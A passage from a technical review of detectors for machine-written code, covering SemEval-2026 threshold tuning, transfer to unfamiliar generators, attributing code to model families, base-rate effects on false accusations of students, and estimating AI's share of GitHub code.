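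A threshold of 1.0 also shows that the scores were badly calibrated, meaning far from accurate probabilities. If the scores had been calibrated on the training data and only the base rate had changed, the prior odds that a file was machine-written would have fallen from about 1.1 to 0.28, a factor of 3.9. The most accurate threshold would then have risen from 0.5 to about 0.8. Raising it to 1.0 helped because the model was nearly certain that many human-written files were machine-written.

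Khamitov reports a similar gain for a support vector machine that used the syntax tree. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 2.15 increased macro F1 from 0.314 to 0.549. These thresholds are distances from the classifier's boundary, so they can exceed 1. But he chose the threshold that worked best on the labelled sample of 1,000 test files and measured the gain on the same files.

| Threshold and test files | Macro F1 |
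|---|---|
| Default threshold, labelled sample | 0.314 |
| Flag nothing, labelled sample | 0.437 |
| Tuned threshold, labelled sample | 0.549 |
| Tuned threshold, full hidden test set | 0.467 |

Flagging no files at all would have achieved about half of the gain on the sample. On the full test set, the tuned detector scored only 0.03 higher than one that flagged nothing. It had scored 0.963 on validation data, so most of the drop in score remained after recalibration. The detector probably rated many human-written files as more likely to be machine-written than files that actually were, and changing the threshold can't correct that ranking.

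Choosing a threshold without labelled test files is harder. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tuned separate thresholds for short, medium and long programs on the validation data. These worked well there but not reliably on the test set. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026), in *Bitzkrieg at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, instead recalibrated two CodeBERT detectors using percentiles. A percentile threshold flags a fixed share of files however high their scores are, which guards against flagging nearly everything. This method works well only if that share is close to the true base rate.

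### Systems that held up better

The organisers' own CodeBERT baseline scored 0.305 on the hidden test set. Several teams more than doubled that.

| System | Main approach | Macro F1, hidden test set |
|---|---|---|
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | Light fine-tuning of a large language model | 0.789 |
| Ispas and Nisioi, CodeBERT | Training that imitates the arrival of a new language | 0.737 |
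| Berdichevsky and colleagues, Qwen3-32B (official entry) | Light fine-tuning of a large language model | 0.730 |
| *mcdok*, Gemma 3 27B | Fine-tuning, then a threshold of 1.0 | 0.698 |
| Yotkova and colleagues | Two measurements of comments, plus simple rules | 0.674 |
| Khamitov | Wording of comments only | 0.638 |

Ispas and Nisioi placed sixth of 81 teams, and *mcdok* placed tenth in an unofficial ranking.

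Berdichevsky and colleagues tried to change their models as little as possible. They drew equal numbers of human and machine-written files from each language, which meant using only about 55,000 of the 500,000 training files. They trained for a single pass at a low learning rate. More training improved scores on familiar code but lowered them on unfamiliar code, as would happen if the models were learning contest-specific rules.

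With this method, fine-tuned models with 8, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 0.450, 0.760 and 0.789, although all three scored at least 0.991 on validation data. The validation scores alone would have given a team little reason to prefer the larger models.

Ispas and Nisioi got their 0.737 from CodeBERT, which has just 125 million parameters and was also the organisers' baseline. They trained on two of the three languages at a time and held out the third. They also hid some comments, text strings and file headers during training so the detector could not depend on them. They split long files into overlapping pieces and combined the detector's results into the final score.

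They set the threshold without using any test labels. Half of its value came from the threshold that worked best on the held-out languages, and half from 1,000 difficult training files that a simple classifier had mislabelled. They did not test these changes one at a time, so we can't tell which of them raised the score from 0.305. But the higher score does show that CodeBERT itself was not what limited the baseline.

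It is also unclear whether pretraining a model on code helps. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026) found in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that ModernBERT, a general-purpose model, beat models pretrained for code. But Khamitov's directly fine-tuned ModernBERT scored 0.243 on the labelled sample, while a CodeBERT version scored 0.403. Teams using the same model got such different results that the training procedure probably matters more than the choice of model.

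### Comments as evidence

Yotkova and colleagues' main classifier was a decision tree that applied at most two successive tests to each program. It used only the share of lines that were comments and the share of words in the comments that were verbs. The tree scored 0.656 on its own, and adding simple rules raised this to 0.674, which put the team in the top 15 per cent.

A related version of the comment-based detector, which also measured syntax errors near the end of the file, scored 0.65 on validation data and 0.64 on the test set. By contrast, a classifier using vectors from GraphCodeBERT scored 0.98 on validation data and 0.25 on the labelled test sample. The comment-based detector was not very accurate, but its validation score was a reliable guide to its performance on other data.

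Khamitov's best detector used only the comments in each file, which it converted to a vector with a general-purpose sentence model. He attributes its success to the instructional tone that language models use in every programming language, with phrases such as "This function computes".

This appears to conflict with the finding that explanatory words made neural detectors flag human code. Both can be true, because a comment's wording may be better evidence than its presence. For example, a researcher's note about a faulty instrument reads differently from a model's description of an obvious loop. Even so, scores between 0.64 and 0.67 suggest that the wording is often not enough to tell human code from machine-written code.

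One rule used by Yotkova and colleagues flagged files whose first line was just the name of a programming language, such as `python`. About 5,000 training files had this line, apparently left over from the formatting of a chatbot's answer. Flagging only these files scored 0.05 higher than flagging no files. The rule worked because the test files had the same leftover formatting. It would miss chatbot code from anyone who copied only the program.

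### Different error rates behind the same score

The best score, 0.789, still leaves a user uncertain about how many innocent people the detector would accuse. At a base rate of 0.22, all of these hypothetical detectors have a macro F1 of about 0.79:

| Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The last detector wrongly flags three times as many people as the first. A university would care a great deal about that difference, but a ranking by macro F1 does not show it.

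Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT mislabelled 14 per cent of labelled test files in C++ and Java, 19 per cent in C and 20 per cent in JavaScript. A detector that flagged nothing would mislabel about 22 per cent of the test files overall, though the base rate may differ between languages.

*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.845, higher than any score in the earlier table. The detector is a fine-tuned UniXcoder, another code model related to CodeBERT. Chauhan and Nur masked names and values in some of the training code and mixed ordinary text into some of it so that the detector would rely less on surface cues.

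Their error rates suggest that this score comes from a different mix of files. They report a recall of 0.938, a precision of 0.794 and a false positive rate of 0.24. The odds that a test file was machine-written must then have been

b/(1 − b) = P/(1 − P) × f/r = 3.85 × 0.24/0.938 = 0.99

This means half the files were machine-written, whereas the labelled sample and the benchmark both suggest about 22 per cent. The same figures imply an accuracy of 0.85, but the paper reports 0.892. If the detector made errors at the same rates at a base rate of 22 per cent, its macro F1 would be 0.76 and nearly half its flags would be wrong. That would still be a good result for the competition, but the published 0.845 isn't comparable with the other teams' scores.

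### Whether a detector can notice unfamiliar input

A detector would do less harm if it gave no verdict on code unlike anything in its training data. An unfamiliar programming language is easy to detect. Yotkova and colleagues built a simple language identifier that agreed with ChatGPT-5.2's labels on 95 per cent of 1,000 test files. But a change in the kind of software did more damage than a change of language, so a detector trained on Python contest solutions also needs a way to recognise when a Python file comes from a research project.

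The *mcdok* result suggests that low confidence is an unreliable warning sign of a wrong verdict. If a detector gives many human-written files a probability close to 1 of being machine-written, a rule that rejects uncertain verdicts won't catch those errors.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested warning signs of this kind on five code models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Some methods used the model's confidence, and others measured how far a program's vector lay from those of the training data. When the researchers changed the mix of syntactic structures in the test programs, classification accuracy fell by 12.6 to 15.7 percentage points. Yet no method reached an AUROC of 0.59 in distinguishing familiar programs from unfamiliar ones, where guessing gives 0.50.

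None of the study's seven tasks involved detecting machine-written code, so the figures may not transfer exactly. The shift from contests to production software may also be easier to spot than a change in syntax. But teams in the competition used two of the five models, and the result shows that accuracy can fall sharply with little warning from individual files.

Unfamiliar data may be easier to recognize in a collection of files than in a single file. In the same study, the models' internal representations of old and new data matched less closely in the settings where performance fell. Averaging a method's scores over 50 files would also raise an AUROC of 0.59 on single files to about 0.95, assuming that the files are independent and the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. A university could therefore check a whole course's submissions for unfamiliarity more reliably than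 one student's.

Even a clear warning shows only that the code is different, and the bound by Ben-David and colleagues implies that a detector can remain accurate on very different code. A direct test needs only a few programs from the new setting that are known to be human-written. If a detector's false positive rate is 5 per cent, the chance that it flags five or more of ten such programs is less than 1 in 10,000, compared with over 99 per cent if the rate has risen to 80 per cent.

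## Naming the model and detecting models absent from training

A new generator can lower a detector's recall but can't raise its false positive rate at a fixed threshold (see section 1). Several experiments show that detectors can catch much of the code from models absent from their training data, but naming the model that wrote it is usually much harder.

### Seven unfamiliar generators

*CoDet-M4* trained detectors on about 400,000 Python, Java and C++ programs, half of them written by GPT-4o and four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. It then tested the detectors on 126 LeetCode solutions, 18 each from GPT-3.5, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, GitHub Copilot, StarCoder, a larger CodeLlama, InstructCodeT5+ and Amazon's CodeWhisperer.

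The best detector, a fine-tuned UniXcoder, flagged 110 of the 126 programs. It caught 17 of GPT-3.5's 18 but only 12 of CodeWhisperer's 18. With so few programs, its true recall on CodeWhisperer's code could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 87 per cent.

The test contained no human code, so it measured only recall. Among the training programs from LeetCode and similar sites, 93 per cent were machine-written, so a detector could learn to flag anything that looked like a LeetCode solution and do well on the new models.

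An earlier test on familiar generators shows which detectors may have done this. For LeetCode programs, the paper gives the accuracy A and the average R of the two classes' recalls, and 91.9 per cent of the test programs were machine-written. Since A = br + (1 − b)(1 − f) and R = (r + 1 − f)/2,

r = (A − 2(1 − b)R) / (2b − 1) and f = 1 + r − 2R

| Detector | Recall, new generators | Recall, familiar generators | False positive rate, LeetCode |
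|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 87% | 99.7% | 4% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 86% | 94% | 48% |
| Support vector machine | 80% | 78% | 61% |
| CodeBERT | 50% | 98% | 24% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 29% | 39% | 3% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. A sixth detector, CodeT5, caught 66 per cent of the new models' code, but its published LeetCode scores duplicate another detector's scores on Python, so its error rates can't be calculated.

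The support vector machine's recall of 80 per cent is weak evidence of transfer if the classifier also flags 61 per cent of human LeetCode solutions. UniXcoder's result is much better evidence. CodeBERT lost almost half its recall, but the new programs also came from a different collection, so the change of generator may not explain the whole loss.

UniXcoder missed some machine-written code when the models were new, but when the tasks were new its main error was flagging human code. By the same formula, on short snippets and beginners' exercises, with machine-written code from the five familiar generators, it caught 98 per cent of the machine-written programs but flagged 84 per cent of the human ones.

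### Leaving one model out

Pordanesh and colleagues included human code when they tested detectors on code from models absent from training. They trained GPTSniffer and the Bukhari detector on programs by two of their three models, using both GitHub functions and contest problems, and tested them on programs by the third. The training and test sets shared no problems.

The table shows recall for each model with and without its code in the training data. The first figure in each range comes from GitHub functions and the second from contest problems.

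| Generator | Bukhari, model familiar | Bukhari, model left out | GPTSniffer, model familiar | GPTSniffer, model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89–0.95 | 0.59 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.83–0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93–0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.66 |

Precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. If half the programs in each test were human-written, the false positive rate was 3 to 9 per cent. On a new task set, the same detectors had a precision of between 0.27 and 0.63.

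The drop in recall depended on both the detector and the generator. When left out of training, Claude's code was the hardest for GPTSniffer to detect and the easiest for the Bukhari detector. A good result on one new model therefore does not reliably predict the result on another.

More varied training data didn't reliably help. The Bukhari detector's average recall on Gemini's GitHub functions was 0.28 after training on GitHub functions by just one other model. It rose to 0.82 in the test above, where the training data covered two other models and both task sets. For GPT-4o, the same change lowered recall from 0.71 to 0.59. These comparisons are rough because the single-model tests used only GitHub functions, while the two-model tests also included contest problems.

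### Whether detectors have a half-life

Djire argued in October 2026 that detectors have a "half-life", becoming obsolete as generators evolve. The evidence is that GPTSniffer and DetectCodeGPT flagged almost every program, as described in section 1.

This shows that the detectors failed to transfer, but not that they had become outdated. An outdated detector would miss code by newer models, whereas these two caught nearly all the machine-written code and failed on the 18 human programs. At a fixed threshold, a change of generator can't cause errors on human programs.

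The generators weren't new either. They are the seven from the *CoDet-M4* test, which date from about 2022 to 2023, and Djire used the same 126 machine-written programs. GPTSniffer was trained in 2023 on code from ChatGPT, one of the seven. In its creators' own tests that year, GPTSniffer had already flagged most human-written GitHub snippets (see section 4). The paper's reference for DetectCodeGPT points to a different detector, so it is unclear which program produced the result.

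GPTZero, the third detector in the study, made the same kind of error. Its published scores imply that it flagged 15 of the 18 human programs as machine-written, along with 16 to 18 of the programs from each generator.

To measure a half-life, researchers would have to keep the detector, threshold, tasks and human programs fixed, and collect solutions from models released in successive years. The study by Rahman and colleagues in section 3 comes closest to this. It found that GPTZero's recall was higher for GPT-OSS than for the older GPT-3.5, and higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Claude 3 Haiku. Two pairs of models can't establish a trend, but they show that code from newer models isn't always harder to detect.

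### Language models as judges

Djire also prompted eight general-purpose language models to judge who had written each program. In one prompt, Djire asked only for a verdict. In the other three, Djire first told the model to examine wording (such as names and comments), structure and layout, or wording together with the program's purpose.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the seven generators for four of the judges. Guessing would give 0.50.

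| Judge | Plain prompt | Wording | Structure | Wording and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76–0.96 | 0.43–0.77 | 0.59–0.86 | 0.57–0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.49–0.94 | 0.37–0.77 | 0.53–0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.42–0.50 | 0.47–0.56 | 0.44–0.81 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.08–0.50 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.14–0.56 | 0.17–0.67 |

GPT-5-mini did best with the plain prompt, while the other three generally improved with extra guidance. *AICD Bench* similarly found that a list of cues helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and hurt Gemma 3. A prompt that improves one judge therefore has to be retested before anyone uses it with another.

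Average detection rates also hide large differences between generators. With the wording prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 rarely flagged human code and caught about 17 of ChatGPT's 18 programs, but only one or two of CodeWhisperer's. UniXcoder had also done poorly on CodeWhisperer's programs. But both results come from the same 18 programs, so they aren't independent evidence that CodeWhisperer's code is hard to detect.

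Gemini 3 Flash had an accuracy of 0.08 on CodeWhisperer with the plain prompt, so reversing all its verdicts would have raised its accuracy to 0.92. It evidently responded to some difference between the two classes of programs but assigned the labels the wrong way round.

Some of the published scores for GPT-5-mini can't be right for a test of 18 human and 18 machine-written programs. With the wording-and-purpose prompt, its accuracy on ChatGPT's code is 0.83 and its F1 is 0.40. An accuracy of 0.83 means six errors among 36 programs, which would make F1 at least 0.80. Some verdicts may be missing, so the size of GPT-5-mini's decline is uncertain.

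Older judges did poorly in other tests too. In *CoDet-M4*, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.42 after seeing one labelled example. It detected 67 per cent of its own code but only 38 per cent of Llama 3.1's. The much better result for gpt-6-sol in section 1 suggests that judges have improved, although that test used commits rather than standalone programs.

### Naming the family

A company investigating a security flaw may want to know which model wrote the code. *AICD Bench* tests a coarser version of this task, in which a classifier must label each program as written by a human or by one of 11 model families, such as Qwen or Llama.

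The mean macro F1 was 0.149 for generators in the training data and 0.046 for new generators from the same families. These averages include several classifiers that had learned almost nothing. Across the whole test, five of the 15 trained classifiers scored about 0.054, which a classifier would get by giving every program the most common label. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored about 0.054 when the researchers simply prompted it to name the family.

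The best classifier, based on ModernBERT, scored 0.328. The table shows how it classified each family's code. It assigned the remaining code to the wrong family.

| Actual family | Named correctly | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 81% | 1% |
| StarCoder | 37% | 48% |
| Gemma | 31% | 16% |
| Granite | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen | 24% | 11% |
| Mistral | 23% | 16% |
| Phi | 22% | 7% |
| Yi | 19% | 9% |
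| Gemini | 18% | 8% |
| Llama | 17% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 7% | 15% |

The classifier was fairly good at detecting machine-written code but poor at identifying which model family had written it. Averaged over the families, it named the correct family for 28 per cent of machine-written programs, though it recognised 85 per cent as the work of some model. It mislabelled only 0.4 per cent of human programs.

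OpenAI's code was easiest to attribute, probably because that family contained only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The classifier labelled about 54 per cent of Gemini's programs as Gemma's. The benchmark counts these as errors, although Google develops both.

### When accuracy hides a failure to name anything

Subtask B of the SemEval competition set a similar problem, with ten model families and a human class. Chauhan and Nur fine-tuned CodeBERT for it and reached 88.4 per cent accuracy but a macro F1 of just 0.086, because 88.4 per cent of the programs were human-written.

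A classifier that labels everything human has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.884 for the human class, so its F1 for that class is 0.938. Its F1 for each of the other ten classes is 0, which makes the average over all 11 classes 0.085. The paper gives 0.091 for this baseline and concludes that CodeBERT did worse than labelling everything human, but 0.085 is almost exactly CodeBERT's score.

To discourage this, the researchers weighted mistakes on rare classes more heavily during training. Macro F1 rose to 0.345 on validation data, while accuracy fell to 78.7 per cent. Naming more programs correctly raises accuracy, so the researchers can't be right to describe each lost point of accuracy as machine-written code that the classifier now names correctly.

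The lost accuracy must come from human code. If m is the share of machine-written programs that the classifier names correctly, then

0.884(1 − f) + 0.116m = 0.787

The false positive rate f is between 0.11 and 0.24 for any value of m. The classifier got better at naming models by attributing at least 11% of human-written programs to a model.

### Why naming is harder than detection

A classifier that correctly names the model behind a program has also correctly detected that the program is machine-written. If it mistakes Llama's code for Qwen's, it has still recognised the code as machine-written. Its naming accuracy therefore cannot exceed its detection accuracy on the same programs.

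Related models also differ less from one another than from people. If two models each write half of a collection, no classifier can name the right one more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between their code. With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 60 per cent. If the TV between human code and the two models' combined output is 0.8, a detector can be right at most 90 per cent of the time on an even mix of human and machine-written code.

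In *CoDet-M4*, UniXcoder's macro F1 was 0.99 for detecting machine-written code but 0.66 for identifying whether a human or one of five models wrote it. Most of the confusion was between CodeQwen 1.5 and Nxcode, a retrained version of CodeQwen 1.5. Chauhan and Nur suggest broader reasons why models write similar code, including overlapping training data, similar architectures and the limited number of ways to solve a contest problem.

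A detector can catch code from a new model if that code resembles the code of any model in the training data. Naming the new model's family is harder, because its code must resemble that of the family's other models more than any other code. A company may change a model's training data or size between versions, which can weaken that resemblance.

None of this makes naming impossible. *Code Fingerprints* reached an average F1 of 93 per cent on programs without comments and 98 per cent on programs with them. Its classifier had to choose between DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT, which had all solved the same LeetCode problems in C, Go, Java and Python. It worked in three steps:

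1. UniXcoder converts a program to a vector.
2. A small network estimates the part of the vector that depends on the task. Training makes this part similar for different models' solutions to the same problem.
3. The classifier subtracts that part and names the model from what remains.

The task-related part alone gave an accuracy of 25 per cent, which is chance with four models, so the subtraction removed little information about the author. The subtraction also helped only slightly, raising accuracy on Java programs without comments from 92.7 to 93.2 per cent.

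The favourable conditions probably explain more of the gap between this result and *AICD Bench*. The test had four equally common candidates instead of 12 unequal classes, used the same tasks and prompts for every model, and included no human code or code from models outside the list. The classifier would still name one of the four if a fifth model had written the program, as happens with a human author outside the candidate list.

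Comments helped the classifier most when it was tested on a programming language absent from its training data. After training on C, Go and Java, its accuracy on Python was 70 per cent without comments and 93 per cent with them. A model's commenting style seems to carry over between languages better than its coding style, but anyone can remove this evidence by deleting the comments.

### Models and agents from 2026

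The generators in these tests are well behind current ones. Pordanesh and colleagues used models from mid-2024. The newest in *AICD Bench* date from mid-2025, and the benchmark includes no Claude models. Rahman and colleagues tested a slightly newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025. No detector appears to have been tested on standalone programs written by an identified model released in 2026.

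Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on commits made by coding agents, which can plan a change and edit several files. A commit includes a message and the pattern of changes across files as well as the code, so their results don't show how well a detector would recognise the same agent's code on its own.

Researchers can often find coding agents' work without analysing style. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of 12 agents, using bot accounts, commit messages, author names and configuration files. Relying on bot accounts alone would have understated Claude Code's presence thirtyfold. Configuration files can overstate an agent's presence, since a project may contain settings for the coding tool Cursor even if nobody has used it there.

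Signed commits could supply labelled code for testing detectors on each new generation of agents. A signature shows that an agent took part, but a person may have written or revised some of the lines. Researchers would need to separate those lines before counting a detector's misses.

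## Using a detector when the share of machine-written code is low or unknown

A detector can be good enough to estimate what share of a large collection of programs is machine-written, but not good enough to judge a particular program. An economist studying the spread of AI may only need the estimate, while a university usually wants to know whether a particular student's program is machine-written. An accusation depends on precision, the share of flagged programs that are actually machine-written, which is poor when few programs are. A researcher estimating the total can correct for false flags if they know how common those are.

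### The base-rate fallacy

Suppose a medical test is right 99 per cent of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because the 1 per cent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how common the disease is and so expect that chance to be near 99 per cent.

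Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives an example from software that watches computer networks for break-ins. A small installation might produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If the software catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one harmless entry in 100,000, it produces about 10 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms are wrong. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless entry in 1,000, about 98 per cent are wrong.

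Missed intrusions reduce precision much less than false alarms do. At the lower false alarm rate, if the software catches 70 per cent of the intrusion entries rather than all, precision falls only from 66 to 58 per cent. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such systems. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

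A security officer who ignores alarms will miss intrusions, but a teacher might make the opposite mistake of believing every flag a detector raises, and so accuse innocent students.

### A course with 200 students

Suppose 200 students each submit a program and 20 of the programs are machine-written. The table starts with a detector that has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, then changes one error rate at a time. Chauhan and Nur reported the higher false positive rate, 0.24, on unfamiliar code.

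| Situation | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts and assignment | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| New way of prompting | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| New kind of assignment | 0.90 | 0.24 | 18 | 43 | 29% |

With the new prompts, eight more students escape detection, but the number wrongly flagged stays at nine. The new assignment adds 34 false flags and leaves the number of correct ones unchanged. A university that looked only at precision would see it fall by different amounts in the two cases, and might not notice that only the new assignment causes more honest students to be flagged.

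By the precision formula in section 1, halving recall reduces precision as much as doubling the false positive rate does. Halving recall once, from 0.90 to 0.45, already removes much of the detector's value, but a false positive rate that starts at 0.05 can double four times, to 0.80. False positive rates that high occurred in the competition described in section 7.

Precision also depends on how many students used a model, which the university does not know.

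| Machine-written programs out of 200 | Familiar conditions | New way of prompting | New kind of assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 49% | 34% | 16% |
| 20 | 67% | 53% | 29% |
| 44 | 84% | 74% | 51% |
| 100 | 95% | 91% | 79% |

The row for 44 programs uses the same base rate as *AICD Bench*, 22 per cent. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above f/(r + f). That threshold is about 5 per cent (11 students) in familiar conditions and 21 per cent (43 students) with the new kind of assignment.

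A detector is much more reliable when it leaves a program unflagged than when it flags one. In the original example, it leaves 173 programs unflagged, and only two of them are machine-written. Axelsson found the same asymmetry in network logs, where intrusions are so rare that the absence of an alarm is almost always correct.

### Flagging the same student twice

A cautious teacher might wait for a second flag before accusing anyone. This would work very well if the two results were independent. The odds that a flagged program in the course is machine-written are two to one, and a second independent flag would multiply them by r/f, or 18, raising them to 36 to one.

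Running the same detector on the same program again adds no evidence, because it will usually return the same score. A second detector trained on similar data adds less evidence than it seems to. In *AICD Bench*, every trained detector flagged some of the same human-written files as machine-written.

The student's next assignment is new evidence, but it isn't independent of the last one, because each student's habits persist (see section 6). Suppose the same 20 students use a model for both assignments, and the detector has a 0.90 probability of flagging each of their programs. It then flags about 16 of these students twice. The number of honest students it flags twice depends on how the 5 per cent false positive rate is spread across all honest students.

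| False positive rate among the 180 honest students | Honest students flagged twice | Precision of a double flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for everyone, independently each time | 0.45 on average | 97% |
| 41% for 18 students, 1% for the other 162 | 3 | 84% |
| 100% for nine students, 0% for the other 171 | 9 | 64% |

All three cases produce nine false flags on the first assignment, so testing on one assignment can't distinguish them. In the last case, a double flag is slightly less reliable than a single one, because the second check clears none of the nine honest students and misses two of the students who used a model.

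Accusing every student who is flagged at least once during the term would be worse. With ten assignments and independent errors, the detector would flag 72 of the 180 honest students (40 per cent) at least once.

### Can a detector meet a strict limit on false accusations?

One counterargument is that a good enough detector makes these problems small. If the false positive rate in the course were 0.5 per cent and recall stayed at 0.90, the detector would wrongly flag about one student, and its precision would be 95 per cent.

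Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found a prose detector that can meet this limit. They tested three commercial detectors and one open detector on 1,992 passages of news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. The machine-written passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

They propose that an institution first choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much machine-written text the detectors still catch, because any detector can meet a cap by flagging almost nothing. Pangram was the only one of the four that met a cap of 0.5 per cent without losing much recall. Its error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages and slightly higher on short ones. Epoch AI's later test, described in section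 5, found no false positives for Pangram.

These results are good evidence that detection can, in principle, be useful even when base rates are low. But the passages contained no code, and a threshold that meets a cap on one sample of human writing may not meet it on another.

*From Tokens to Files* provides the nearest equivalent for code. Its detector compares two versions of a small language model, one trained further on human code and the other on machine-written code. The researchers set thresholds intended to flag 1 per cent of human files, then tested four variants of the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The variants flagged between 0.55 and 0.81 per cent of the files.

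In this unusually large test on human code, the average false positive rate stayed below its target, but in the worst programming language the rate was about ten times the average, which would mean roughly 5 to 8 per cent. One variant of the detector also marks individual lines as machine-written, and it wrongly marked 17 per cent of the lines in these human files. These line marks are the detector's least reliable output, so they don't give a teacher proof that code is machine-written.

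Recall was the greater weakness. The researchers tested the detector on *AICD Bench* and the Droid collection without retraining it, using thresholds set separately to flag 1 per cent of the human-written files in each. The best variant caught 15.9 per cent of the machine-written files in *AICD Bench* and 14.5 per cent in Droid. At the *AICD Bench* rates, the detector would correctly flag about three students in the course and wrongly flag about two. Its precision would be 64 per cent, no better than in the original example, and it would miss 17 of the 20 machine-written programs.

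After training on labelled files from the Droid collection, one variant caught 94 per cent of that collection's machine-written files at the same false positive rate. A university could try to build a similar training set by collecting old student solutions to an assignment and having several models solve it. New assignments have no old solutions, however, and a detector is most likely to fail on them.

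No published experiment appears to show a code detector keeping its false positive rate below 0.5 per cent on unfamiliar assignments while still catching most machine-written code. A single course would be too small to show this, because a detector that flags none of 180 human-written programs could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 1.7 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 600 human-written programs without a single flag.

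### Estimating a total from unreliable flags

A detector can be too unreliable to accuse anyone and still give a good estimate of how much code is machine-written. Let q be the share of programs that it flags. Some of those flags are correct and the rest are false, so

q = rb + f(1 − b)

Solving for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the course, the detector flags 27 of 200 programs, so q is 0.135. With the correct error rates, b is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 0.10. This gives the right total of 20 machine-written programs, even though a third of the flags are false, but it doesn't identify which programs they are.

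The result depends on knowing f. If the false positive rate on this assignment were 0.135, we would expect the detector to flag 27 programs in a class where nobody had used a model. We can't distinguish the two situations by the number of flags alone.

In a group this small, chance also affects the estimate, which would usually fall between about 6 and 14 per cent even with the right error rates. Chance errors almost cancel out in a collection of millions of functions, but a wrong value for f or r biases the estimate by the same amount however much code the researchers collect.

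### The estimate for GitHub

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Python code on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of the functions US developers contributed at the end of 2024. The estimates were 23 to 24 per cent for Germany and France, 20 per cent for India, and lower still for China and Russia.

The study's detector resembles GPTSniffer but uses GraphCodeBERT. According to the 2025 preprint, its training data included 4,000 human-written functions. Some came from GitHub in 2018, before capable coding models were available, and others came from HumanEval and a related collection, which researchers built to test whether models write correct code.

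To make a machine-written counterpart to each human-written function, the researchers had one language model describe what the function did and another write new code from the description. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers used separate models to keep the new function from resembling the original too closely.

Daniotti and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on functions held back from training. They then ran it on 5 million functions from 31 million commits that 160,097 developers made between 2019 and 2024. In the preprint, they kept a function only if a commit had changed more than 80 per cent of its lines. This makes it more likely that each function had one main author, but it leaves out small edits, where AI use may be more or less common.

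The preprint derives the correction above and takes r and f from the labelled functions. The next table shows how much the corrected result depends on those two values. Its numbers are illustrative, not from the study, and are calculated for a detector that flags 30 per cent of all functions.

| Recall | False positive rate | Estimated share of machine-written code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 29% |
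| 0.90 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 27% |

Underestimating the false positive rate makes the estimate too high, while overestimating recall makes it too low. If both errors occur, they partly cancel out, as in the last row.

An error in the assumed false positive rate distorts the corrected estimate most when little code is machine-written. Suppose the true share is 2 per cent, recall is 0.90 and the false positive rate is 0.05, so the detector flags 6.7 per cent of programs. A researcher who assumes a false positive rate of 0.04 will estimate a share of 3.1 per cent, and one who assumes 0.06 will estimate 0.8 per cent. If the true share were 30 per cent, the same two mistakes would give estimates of 30.8 and 29.2 per cent. A detector can therefore measure widespread AI use far more reliably than early adoption.

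Daniotti and colleagues tested their detector on code from newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, according to the study's 2026 replication data) and on code from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The detector still worked in both tests, but with "somewhat lower accuracy". Retraining it on the newer models' code improved its accuracy.

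If accuracy was lower because the detector missed machine-written code, the 29 per cent figure may be too low. The check on real conversations is especially useful because people ask for code in ways that a researcher's fixed prompt doesn't reproduce.

The estimate is also close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed about AI use in their own coding. This is weaker support, because those companies write mostly private code in many languages and may define AI-written code differently, so the figures could agree without measuring the same thing.

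### Measuring false positives on old code

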